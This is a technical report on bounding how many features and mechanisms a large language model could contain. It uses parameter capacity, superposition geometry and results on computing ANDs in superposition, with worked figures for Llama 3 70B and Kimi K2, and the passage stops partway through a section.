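# Estimating how many mechanisms a frontier AI model could contain from its capacity

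## What is being counted, and how capacity could bound it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes its predictions using a very large set of numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts until the predictions are good. Whatever the model has learned is stored in those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out from the parameters what computations they carry out, and one of its basic unknowns is how many separate computations a large model contains. Nobody can yet count them, but a model's capacity limits how many there could be, because the model has a finite number of parameters and each holds a limited amount of information.

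### The parts of a network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The length of this list is the model's width. The residual stream passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both parts take the residual stream as input and add their results back to it.

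Inside the MLP, a matrix of parameters turns the residual stream into a longer list of numbers. Each position in this list is a neuron. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each number, and another matrix brings the result back to the original width. The simplest nonlinear function in use is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A model's activations are the numbers that appear in its residual stream and neurons while it processes a text. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends.

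Single neurons are poor units for counting computations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a polysemantic neuron in a small language model, one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense. One can apply a random linear transformation to its activations, undo it in the weights that follow, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out for word embeddings in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

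### Features, mechanisms and superposition

Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this passage mentions a dog". The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, the space whose coordinates are the activations. Bricken and colleagues write the activations **x** on a given input as

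**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

where **b** is a constant, each **d** is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on that input. For most features f is zero most of the time. This condition is sparsity: only a few of the possible features are active on any one input.

The formula makes the definition of a feature look more settled than it is. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and wrote with one in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron. They also warned against fixing a definition too early. Some disagreements about how many features a model has come from different definitions of a feature.

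A mechanism is a piece of computation in the weights that turns some features into others. For example, some weights might take "the text is in French" and "the last word was a feminine article" and make feminine nouns more likely. A circuit is a small network of connected computations that performs one task inside the larger network. Researchers disagree about how finely to divide the weights into mechanisms. The French example could count as a single mechanism, or as one mechanism for each noun.

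In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The layer's width therefore doesn't cap the number of features, as it would if each feature needed its own dimension. Overlap causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up some of every other active feature whose direction overlaps it.

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of superposition with two conditions. The feature directions must overlap, and a single decoder (a procedure for reading feature values from the activations) must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The first condition excludes a case that is easy to mistake for superposition. If two features are each aligned with one neuron and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees in the plane of the two neurons, each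 neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, are therefore weak evidence of superposition on their own.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition stores two features, f₁ and f₂, in a layer with one dimension. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. The layer holds a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, so the first feature contributes +1 when present and the second contributes −1. The first feature is read by applying ReLU to h, and the second by applying ReLU to −h.

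When neither feature is present, h is 0 and both readings are correctly 0. When only the first is present, h is 1 and the readings are 1 and 0. When only the second is present, h is −1 and the readings are 0 and 1. The scheme fails only when both are present, because their contributions cancel, so h and both readings are 0. No decoder could fix this, because h is also 0 when neither feature is present.

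Both features occur together with probability p². If each is present on one input in a hundred, the failure comes once in ten thousand inputs. Shi and colleagues measure the quality of the reading by R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a decoder that does no better than always guessing the average. For this scheme

R² = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which gives about 0.89 when p is 0.1 and about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The ReLU is essential here. A linear decoder, one that can only rescale h and add a constant, never gets above R² = 1/2, however rare the features are. Half of the variation in h comes from the other feature, and a linear decoder has no means of discarding it.

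The obvious alternative is to give the dimension to one feature and ignore the other. The expected squared error is then p, compared with 2p² for the shared scheme, so sharing is better whenever p is below one half. To test which scheme training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks of this size for each setting, varying how sparse the features were and how much the second one mattered. When the features were sparse, training produced the +1/−1 arrangement, and the change from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition was abrupt.

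Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks to compute the absolute values of more features than the networks had neurons. In this kind of computation, called computation in superposition, a network computes more functions than it has neurons, with inputs and outputs sharing neurons. From such results they conjectured that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones. If so, a model may compute far more things than it has neurons. However, they used toy networks and artificial data, and they called it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

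### Why the number matters

Bricken and colleagues describe the goal of mechanistic interpretability as breaking a network into components that people can understand one at a time. They see no way to search or enumerate a large model's possible internal states without such a breakdown, because the volume of those states grows exponentially with the model's size. A complete account of a model would then be a kind of catalogue, with an entry for every feature and every mechanism. The more entries there are, the more work it takes to find them, describe them and check the descriptions. A person reading one entry per second without stopping would finish a million entries in under twelve days, but would need more than 31,000 years to finish a trillion.

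Even a rough upper limit on the number of mechanisms would help. If the limit were small, cataloguing them all would be a large but ordinary engineering project. If it were enormous, the true number might still be small, but nobody could plan on that.

### A ceiling from capacity

Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a network has N parameters and each holds b bits. The whole network then holds N × b bits. Some of that information may specify no mechanism at all, for example if it records passages of training text word for word, so let u be the share that does specify mechanisms. If one mechanism takes c bits to specify on average, then

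number of mechanisms ≤ N × b × u / c.

This inequality is the report's own arithmetic for organising published results, not a theorem from the literature. Here b is bits per parameter, u is utilisation, the fraction of those bits devoted to mechanisms, and c is the number of bits needed to describe each mechanism. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a network has 1,000 parameters, holds 2 bits in each and devotes half of those bits to mechanisms. If each mechanism needs 100 bits, the network has room for at most 10.

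The reasoning is the same as for estimating how many books fit on a shelf. But the value of c depends on where one mechanism ends and the next begins, so the dispute about how to divide up the weights directly affects the estimate. Finer division gives a smaller c and a higher count without any change in the network. If several mechanisms reuse the same weights, c has to be the average capacity used per mechanism after accounting for that sharing, or the formula will put the ceiling too low.

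The value of b also can't be derived from mathematics alone, because a parameter with unlimited precision could hold unlimited information. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about activations: a finite width sets no limit until one specifies how precisely the network can distinguish values. Researchers therefore have to measure b on trained networks, and the inequality is only as reliable as that measurement.

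Errors in the inputs also multiply. If b were uncertain by a factor of 2, u by a factor of 5 and c by a factor of 100, the highest possible answer would be 1,000 times the lowest. In that case, a better value for b would hardly help, and nearly all the effort should go into estimating c.

### Directions, functions and components

In discussions of capacity, it is easy to confuse several quantities. Shi and colleagues list seven, each with its own assumptions. When counting mechanisms, it is important to distinguish the directions a layer can store, the functions a network can compute, and the components a decomposition method returns.

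The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with the layer's width. But a direction does nothing until some weights write a feature into it and other weights read the feature out, so a model can have a huge number of available directions and only a modest number of mechanisms.

Computing a function requires weights. For certain families of simple logical tasks, theorists have proved limits on how many a layer can compute. These limits grow roughly with the square of the layer's width, as does its number of parameters. The ceiling N × b × u / c is the same kind of limit, because it also concerns what the weights can specify.

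The number of components that a method returns is a different quantity, because it depends partly on the researcher's settings. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature that the model uses. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on the same layer of 512 neurons, although the layer's own features did not change between runs. Shi and colleagues note that such a dictionary can split one feature into several latents and still score well on the usual tests. They also note that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several of those tests.

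Parameter decomposition directly splits the network's weights into components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. This makes the components closer to mechanisms as defined above. They are still an estimate of what the network contains, and their number need not equal the number of mechanisms.

### Two example models

Two models with published dimensions illustrate the arithmetic. The smaller is Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model, meaning that every layer applies all of its parameters to every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that it has 80 layers, a residual width of 8,192 and an MLP width of 28,672.

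These dimensions add up to the advertised size. Llama's MLPs use a nonlinear function called SwiGLU, which needs two input matrices and one output matrix, so each MLP has 3 × 8,192 × 28,672 parameters, or about 705 million. Attention adds about 151 million per layer, given the head dimension of 128 listed in *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). The 80 layers together have 68.5 billion. The matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back add 2.1 billion, given the vocabulary of 128,000 tokens listed in *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). The total is 70.5 billion parameters, about four fifths of them in the MLPs.

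The larger example is Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from Moonshot AI. In this design, a layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one MLP, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Kimi K2 Base*, the developer's description of the model, lists 384 experts in a layer, of which 8 process each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token. One of the 61 layers is dense and has no experts. By the same arithmetic as before, the experts in the other 60 layers have about 1.02 trillion parameters, which is nearly the whole model.

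| | Llama 3 70B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Dense | Mixture of experts |
| Layers | 80 | 61 |
| Residual width | 8,192 | 7,168 |
| MLP width | 28,672 | 2,048 per expert |
| MLP neurons in the whole model (calculated) | 2.3 million | 47 million, without the dense layer |
| Total parameters | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
| Parameters active on one token | 70 billion | 32 billion |

Kimi K2 is no longer the newest or the largest open model. Its successor K2.6 keeps the same dimensions, according to NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion of them active. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) describes a model nearly the same size as K2, with 1.05 trillion parameters, but doesn't give its width or number of layers, and several of the calculations need both.

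For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the formula is the total number of parameters, because the weights of an expert that is inactive on one token may specify mechanisms used on other tokens. The 32 billion active parameters instead limit how much of that stored computation Kimi K2 can apply to a single token.

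## How many features one layer can store

The residual stream of Llama 3 70B can have at most 8,192 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more features can fit in superposition. These features are only useful if the model can read them, which gets harder as more of them are active at the same time.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Each direction is a vector of length 1. The overlap of two directions is their inner product, which is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. The layer has width d and stores m features, and μ is the largest overlap permitted between any two directions.

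Random directions are already nearly perpendicular, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a short proof. Build each direction by flipping a coin for every coordinate, writing +1/√d for heads and −1/√d for tails. To find the overlap of two such directions, multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. Each product is +1/d or −1/d with equal chance, so most of the sum cancels. What is left is typically about 1/√d, which is 0.011 at width 8,192. Much larger overlaps are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers, gives

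probability that one pair overlaps by more than μ ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps too much is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). Whenever this is less than 1, some sequence of coin flips produces no bad pair at all, so a suitable set of directions exists. Solving for m gives

m < exp(dμ²/4).

The number of directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width, so doubling the width squares the number. A layer of width 8,192 has room for about 780 million directions if they can overlap by up to 0.1, and about 4 × 10³⁵ if they can overlap by up to 0.2.

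The formula gives a guaranteed minimum, which can be far below the true maximum. For an overlap of 0.05, it gives only 167 directions, although 8,192 perpendicular ones exist. A small change to the argument, drawing more directions than needed and discarding one from each pair that overlaps too much, leaves about ¼ exp(dμ²/2) directions, roughly the square of the original count. At an overlap of 0.1, this raises the guaranteed minimum from 780 million to 1.5 × 10¹⁷.

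The general result behind these counts is the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. By this lemma, a linear map can take any m points, in a space of any dimension, into a space with only about (log m)/δ² dimensions, up to a constant factor, while changing every squared distance between them by at most a fraction δ. If the points are the origin and m perpendicular vectors of length 1, the map keeps the vectors' squared lengths within δ of 1 and the squared distance between any two of them within 2δ of 2. The inner product of two vectors is half the difference between the sum of their squared lengths and the squared distance between them, so after the map it is at most 2δ in absolute value. The map therefore turns m perpendicular directions into m nearly perpendicular ones in a much smaller space.

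Garg and colleagues also use a 2003 theorem of Noga Alon to set an upper limit on the count. The theorem shows that m directions with overlaps below μ need a width of at least order (log m)/(μ² log(1/μ)). The exponential count is therefore close to the best possible, apart from a constant and a factor of log(1/μ) in the exponent.

### The overlap that no arrangement can avoid

The Welch bound gives the smallest overlap that any arrangement of m directions can achieve:

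largest overlap ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1))).

The proof uses the m × m matrix of all the inner products. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Because the directions live in d dimensions, at most d of those eigenvalues are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least m²/d. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves at least m(m − d)/d, spread over the other m(m − 1) entries. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)), so the largest is too.

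For three directions in a plane, the bound is 1/2, and three arrows at 120 degrees to one another meet it. In general, the arrangements that meet the bound are the equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount (restated in Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026).

At width 8,192, the Welch bound is 0.0078 for 16,384 directions and 0.0110 for a million. It never exceeds 0.0111 for any number of directions, so it doesn't limit the number of features. It does limit how many can be active together. If k features are active, each with a value of at most 1, they can change the reading of another feature by up to kμ. Keeping this below 0.5 when μ is at least 0.011 requires k to be at most 45. As Shi and colleagues point out, this limits only what one can prove from the overlaps alone, and a better reading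 method might work with more active features.

### Reading several features at once

Ivanitskiy and colleagues use colours to illustrate the difficulty. They assign red, green and blue to the three arrows at 120 degrees, and represent a colour by adding the arrows in proportion to its red, green and blue parts. A dark red with parts (1/3, 0, 0) then lands on the same point as a salmon pink with parts (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no decoder can tell them apart. If each colour has at most two nonzero parts, this sparsity removes the ambiguity without any change to the directions.

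Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be to store m features when at most k of them are active at once, each with a value between −1 and 1. They compare two ways of reading the features.

The first uses one fixed linear map. Each feature has a probe, a vector whose inner product with the activations estimates that feature. Every estimate must be within a tolerance ε of the true value on every permitted input. A width of order k² log m is enough. If each feature's own direction is its probe and all overlaps are below ε/k, the k active features disturb any reading by less than k × ε/k = ε. Putting μ = ε/k into the count for random directions gives a sufficient width of (4k²/ε²) ln m.

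Garg and colleagues also prove that any linear method needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(m/k), so none can do much better. The proof holds when ε exceeds √5 k^(3/2)/√m, which is a mild condition when m is large. Shi and colleagues state the bound for a fixed ε below 1/2, with k growing no faster than log m.

This lower bound is harder to prove because a probe can point in a different direction from its feature. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" are 60 degrees apart. A "cat" probe perpendicular to the "happy" direction, and a "happy" probe perpendicular to the "cat" direction, read both features perfectly. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of readable features whose directions nearly coincide, so showing that some directions must overlap does not prove the bound.

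The argument uses the table of inner products between all probes and all feature directions. Its diagonal entries are close to 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most the width d. By Alon's theorem, such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry if its rank is too small. The same holds for the table for any subset of the features. So if the width is too small, every group of m/(4k + 1) features includes a pair in which one disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k.

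Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then shows that there are enough such pairs for some probe to respond this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those features shift the reading in the same direction. If an input activates k of these and no others, the reading shifts by more than ε, which contradicts the requirement.

The alternative to a linear map is sparse optimisation, a method from compressed sensing. Among all combinations of features that would produce the observed activations, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. A width of order k log(m/k) is enough for it to recover every combination of k of the m features exactly. Exact recovery also requires noise-free activations and suitable feature directions. Randomly chosen directions are suitable with high probability, but someone would have to check those of a trained network.

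Counting bits shows why a width proportional to k is plausible. Naming 100 active features out of a trillion takes about 3,500 bits, and a vector of 8,192 numbers with 16 bits each has 131,072 bits, so the information easily fits. The k² comes from requiring a linear map to extract that information on every possible input.

This difference matters because a researcher can run an optimisation on recorded activations for as long as necessary, but a neuron in the next layer can't run such a search in a single step. It applies only one linear map and one simple nonlinear function.

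### A worked example at width 8,192

The table applies m = exp(dε²/(4k²)) to a layer of width 8,192. The constant 4 comes from the simple argument about random directions. "No gain" means the formula gives fewer than the 8,192 features that perpendicular directions would provide.

| Active features k | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²²² | 4 × 10⁵⁵ | 8 × 10⁸ |
| 2 | 4 × 10⁵⁵ | 8 × 10¹³ | no gain |
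| 3 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁶ | no gain |
| 5 | 8 × 10⁸ | no gain | no gain |
| 10 | no gain | no gain | no gain |

The counts fall from absurdly large to useless within a few rows of the table. Even at the loosest tolerance, the guarantee ends at seven active features. Discarding bad pairs doubles the exponent and raises 8 × 10⁸ to about 10¹⁷, but the guarantee still ends at nine. Changing the constant therefore has an enormous effect on the counts but little effect on the point at which they become useless.

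For a million features with 100 active and a tolerance of 0.5, the same formula gives a width of 2.2 million. Sparse optimisation would need only about 1,800, assuming the constant 2 in 2k ln(m/k), which holds for typical non-negative inputs and random directions. The 2.2 million figure doesn't prove that a layer of width 8,192 is too narrow, because Garg and colleagues' lower bound leaves its constant unspecified.

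### Typical inputs and the choice of bias

All the linear results so far hold even for the worst possible input, where every active feature pushes the same reading in the same direction. On a typical input, some active features push a reading up and others push it down, so with random directions the total disturbance is about √(k/d), far less than the worst case.

A nonlinear step can make use of this. Suppose each feature is either on or off, and a neuron reports a feature as on when its reading of that feature exceeds a threshold. The neuron's bias, a constant added to its input, sets the threshold. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, when the active features are random, such a scheme with a ReLU identifies them with high probability for k up to order d/log m. If the scheme must work for every possible set of active features, they prove success with random directions only for k up to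 about √(d/log m), which again makes the width grow with k². Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function does not remove the nearly quadratic growth in the worst case, so the improvement depends on typical inputs as well as a threshold.

A reading is near 1 for an active feature and near 0 for an inactive one, but the best threshold is above 1/2. This is because there are far more inactive features than active ones, and the largest of many random disturbances is bigger than the largest of a few. With a width of 8,192, a million features and 100 active ones, the typical disturbance is 0.11. The largest disturbance among the million inactive features is about 5.3 times that, so some inactive feature reaches 0.58 and would be wrongly counted as active with a threshold of 1/2. Among the 100 active features, the largest drop is about 3.0 times the typical disturbance,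 so the lowest active reading is about 0.66. Any threshold between 0.58 and 0.66 separates the two groups.

*Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting widths for random directions and random sets of active features. A threshold of 1/2 needs a width of about 8k ln m. The best threshold needs about k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln m))², which approaches 2k ln m when ln k is small compared with ln m. In that limit, a layer just wide enough to hold m features with the best threshold holds only the fourth root of m with a threshold of 1/2, so a layer that could hold a trillion features would hold only a thousand.

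The effect is smaller at realistic sizes but still large. The next table gives the results of these formulas, and of 2k ln(m/k) for sparse optimisation, at width 8,192.

| Active features k | Threshold at 1/2 | Best threshold | Sparse optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁴⁴ | 10¹⁵² | 10¹⁷⁹ |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁸ | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³⁷ |
| 100 | 28,000 | 7 × 10⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁹ |
| 200 | no gain | no gain | 2 × 10¹¹ |

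These figures are rough. The formulas become exact only as k and m grow without limit, and each marks the middle of a gradual change from failure to success. They also assume random directions, which training may not produce.

Li and colleagues mainly study a harder task, in which a layer computes, for every pair of features, whether both are active. The fourth-root effect also appears in this task, and they tested it in simulations with 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁴, or about a trillion. At a width 35 per cent above the theoretical minimum, every pair was right in 3,984 of 4,096 trials with a well-placed bias, compared with 2 trials with the midpoint bias.

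The required width also depends on how success is defined. This task needs twice as much width to make the expected number of wrong outputs vanish as to get every output right with high probability, again when ln k is small compared with ln m. The requirements differ because many pairs share the same features, so one unusually large disturbance makes a vast number of outputs fail together. In one setting, all 4,096 trials were perfect, but the calculated average number of errors was 2.8 × 10¹⁹ because of failures too rare to appear in the trials. A capacity figure for a layer therefore depends on the bias, the inputs and the definition of "correct", as well as the width.

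### Measuring the tolerated overlap in real models

None of these formulas shows how much overlap trained models tolerate. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, tries to measure this from token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to its tokens before the first layer. For each of several dozen open models, Guha computed the overlap between every pair of embeddings. Most pairs are unrelated and have overlaps near zero, while related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" have larger overlaps. Guha takes the mean overlap plus two standard deviations as the boundary between the two groups, and treats this value as the overlap the model tolerates.

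The models fell into two groups. In the first, mostly smaller models, the value exceeded 0.2. Their embeddings were not close to perpendicular, so Guha drew no conclusion about these models' capacity. In the second, the value stayed below 0.1, and Guha converted the overlap into a number of directions.

The usual formula for random directions gave implausible answers. For Llama 2 7B, with a width of 4,096 and an overlap of 0.0645, it allowed about 8 directions, or 277 with a constant fitted to simulations. The model has 32,000 tokens. Guha therefore used gradient descent to spread sets of vectors as far apart as possible, and fitted a new formula to the results:

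m ≤ d exp(dμ²/1.293).

A version with more fitted constants produced the published counts, some of which follow.

| Model | Width | Tolerated overlap | Estimated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 4.4 × 10⁷ |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 8.5 × 10⁹ |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.068 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ |

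The first three models have the same width, but their estimates differ by a factor of almost 200 million, entirely because the tolerated overlap varies by a little more than a factor of two. Guha calls the two-standard-deviation rule a heuristic and the absolute counts unreliable, and recommends using the counts only to compare models.

Even the comparisons look doubtful, because the formula assumes that no pair exceeds the tolerated overlap, whereas the measurement uses a value that a few per cent of pairs normally exceed. Overlaps between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√d, so the measured tolerance would be about 2/√d and the fitted formula would return about 22 times the width, whether there were a hundred thousand directions or a billion. The same mismatch explains why the usual formula seemed to fail for Llama 2 7B, so that failure is not good evidence that training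 packs directions unusually well.

The fit also covers only 2,000 to 32,000 vectors at widths up to 4,096, and most of the published counts lie far outside that range. As Guha acknowledges, nobody has shown that the same tolerance applies to features inside the model as to token embeddings. The numbers illustrate how strongly such a count depends on the assumed overlap, but they are poor estimates of how many features a model could store.

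### Why sparsity matters more than width

The required width depends on the number of stored features only through its logarithm, so a layer can store many more features with a modest increase in width. With 100 active features and the best threshold, Li and colleagues' formula gives a required width of about 6,900 for a million stored features and about 11,000 for a trillion. Doubling the number of active features to 200, with only a million stored, raises the required width more, to about 14,500.

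On typical inputs, capacity depends mostly on the ratio d/k, so doubling k reduces it about as much as halving the width. In the worst case, capacity depends roughly on d/k², so doubling k is like dividing the width by four. Developers publish the widths of open models, and those of the large models in the table above differ by little more than a factor of two. The number of features active at once, k, is unknown, and estimates of it could be off by far more than that. k also has to include everything active in the residual stream. Li and colleagues calculate that if the features being read make up a quarter of the active directions, the required width is four times as large, because the other three quarters also add interference.

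A layer of width 8,192 could store about 10²¹ features if k, the number active at a time, is about 50. Researchers have so far extracted millions of features from a single model. If k is several hundred, superposition may not work at all with simple thresholds, although sparse optimisation might still recover the features. Without a good estimate of k, storage capacity gives almost no useful upper limit on the number of features.

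Garg and colleagues note that a layer takes only as many linear readings of the previous layer as it has neurons, no matter how many features the previous layer stores. Each MLP in Llama 3 70B has 28,672 neurons. The proven limits on how much such a layer can compute are far lower than the limits on how much it can store.

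## How many features and circuits a network can compute

Theorists who study how much a network can compute usually use the logical AND as their example. Each input feature is either on (1) or off (0), and the AND of two features is 1 only when both are on. For example, a model might combine "the text is in French" with "the text is a recipe" to get "the text is a recipe in French".

One ReLU neuron can compute an AND exactly, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A layer with D neurons can therefore compute D ANDs, one per neuron. Computation in superposition raises that number by using each neuron in many ANDs. Below, m is the number of input features and m′ is the number of features computed from them.

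### A limit from counting tasks

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a limit by counting the tasks a network must be able to perform. The paper fixes the architecture and requires that, for every ordered list of m′ ANDs, some setting of the parameters makes the network compute that list. The order matters because later layers read each output from its own assigned place.

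Two different lists need two different settings of the parameters, because a network with the same parameters always gives the same outputs. With B bits, there are only 2^B settings. Three ANDs, for example, can stand in six orders, and two bits distinguish only four of them, so the parameters must hold at least three bits. In general, m′ ANDs can stand in m′! orders, which requires

log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44 m′ bits.

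For a million ANDs, the order alone takes 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per AND. If the network must also accept any choice of pairs from a million input features, that adds about 20 bits per AND. The total is still of order m′ log m′.

A layer that takes D numbers to D numbers has D² parameters. If the number of layers and the bits per parameter are both fixed, the network's total capacity in bits is proportional to D², and so

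m′ ≤ constant × D² / log D.

At Llama 3 70B's MLP width of 28,672, a square matrix has 822 million parameters, not far from the 705 million in the real MLP. If each parameter held one bit, the limit from ordering would be about 35 million ANDs, and with two bits, about 67 million. Both are more than a thousand times the number of neurons, but far fewer than the exponential number of features that a layer can store.

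The proof uses no facts about neurons or activation functions, so it applies to any program controlled by a string of parameters. It also applies to a task that involves no logic. Adler and Shavit consider a network that only has to rearrange m features into any requested order. There are m! possible orders, so this also takes on the order of m log m bits.

Real networks make mistakes, and a version of the proof allows for them. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which switches on exactly one AND in the list, and allow it to fail on a fraction ε of them. They choose these inputs because, if the list covers a small share of all possible pairs, an input with two active features usually triggers none of the listed ANDs, and a network that always outputs zeros is nearly always right. If two orderings disagree on more than 2ε of the test inputs, no single network can be within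 ε of both, so the two orderings still need different parameters. At least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! orderings disagree with one another by this much. For a million ANDs and ε = 0.1, the requirement drops from 18.5 million bits to 14.5 million.

The limit is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. The network then needs at least m′ log₂(P/m′) bits, where P is the number of possible pairs. This is still of order m′ log m′ if the list is a small selection from the possible pairs, but only of order m′ if it contains a fixed share of them.

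### A design that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also design a network that computes any such list with a width of order √m′ log m′. They assume that at most two input features are active at once. Each feature has a random set of about log m neurons, and when the feature is on, it adds 1 to every neuron in its set. The feature can be read from the average over its set, which is at least 1 if the feature is on and close to 0 if it is off, because random sets of this size rarely overlap much.

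Each AND has its own random set of neurons in the next layer, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. The weights send both inputs of the AND to every neuron in the channel, and each neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron receives 1 when both inputs are on, 0 when one is on and −1 when neither is on. The ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so the neuron is active only when both inputs are on. The next matrix averages over each channel to get the value of its AND and writes it to a new random set of neurons, where later layers can use it.

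Reading the features and sending them to the channels are both linear operations, so one can multiply their matrices into a single D × D matrix before running the network. The network then doesn't have to list all m features as an intermediate step, which would take m neurons.

The main source of error is chance overlap between channels. If an input appears in t ANDs, its signal goes to about t log m′ neurons. Two active inputs that share no AND then overlap by chance in about (t log m′)²/D neurons. With t = m′^(1/4) and D = √m′ log m′, this comes to about log m′ chance overlaps, few enough for averaging and a further threshold to remove. With larger t, the signals from chance overlaps would overwhelm the real ones.

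Inputs that appear in more than m′^(1/4) ANDs therefore need a different treatment. For a million ANDs, these are the inputs that appear in more than 31. There can be at most about 63,000 of them, because a million two-input ANDs have only two million input slots. Each of these inputs has one random set of neurons that it uses for all its ANDs, and the network reads an AND from the neurons that its two inputs share. Another, more complicated scheme handles ANDs that combine a frequently used input with a rarely used one.

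The finished network outputs exactly 0 or 1 for every AND, so any number of these networks can be connected in sequence without errors building up. In theory, the width is within a factor of √log m′ of the minimum, but the gap is still large at realistic sizes. With constants dropped and logarithms taken to base 2, a width of 28,672 is enough for about 1.9 million ANDs, while the upper limit from counting is 35 million at one bit per parameter.

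Assuming two active inputs is a more serious restriction. Adler and Shavit extend the design to k active inputs, but this increases the width by a factor of order k2^k log m. For ten active inputs, k2^k is about 10,000. Their limit is close to what their design achieves only when almost all inputs are inactive.

### Computing every pair at once

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes far more ANDs with far fewer neurons, covering every pair of m features. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are on. To read the AND of "French" and "recipe", you average the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both.

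All of these neurons fire when both features are on. If only "French" is on, a neuron fires wrongly when its subset also contains a third feature that is on. Each subset includes each feature with probability p = log² m/√D, so a pair of features shares about log⁴ m neurons, and only a fraction p of those also include a given third feature. The wrong signals therefore shrink in proportion to 1/√D as the layer gets wider.

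For a fixed number of active features, a width of order log⁸ m/ε² keeps the error of every AND below ε. This assumes that each feature arrives on its own input line. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the required width is of order √m/ε², up to logarithms. (The abstract of the paper gives m^(2/3), which is weaker.)

Both results are asymptotic, meaning they describe growth as m becomes very large. Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. A million features have 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so even with the unknown constant set to 1 and no allowance for ε, sharing neurons between pairs would reduce the number of neurons by only a factor of 20 compared with using one per pair.

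Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains the AND of every pair of input features, in the sense that a suitable linear map can read each one from its neurons. Finding such an AND in a model's activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses it. Training also may not produce an efficient arrangement even if one exists. The toy network in *Compressed Computation* (2025), trained on this same task, learned dense circuits instead of the sparse ones that Hänni and colleagues describe.

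### Why a regular task is cheaper

These widths seem to violate Adler and Shavit's limit. A million features have half a trillion pairs. Assuming one bit per parameter, the counting argument implies that a network needs a width of about 4 million to be able to compute the ANDs of all these pairs in any requested order. Hänni and colleagues' result gives a width of only about a thousand, ignoring logarithms and ε.

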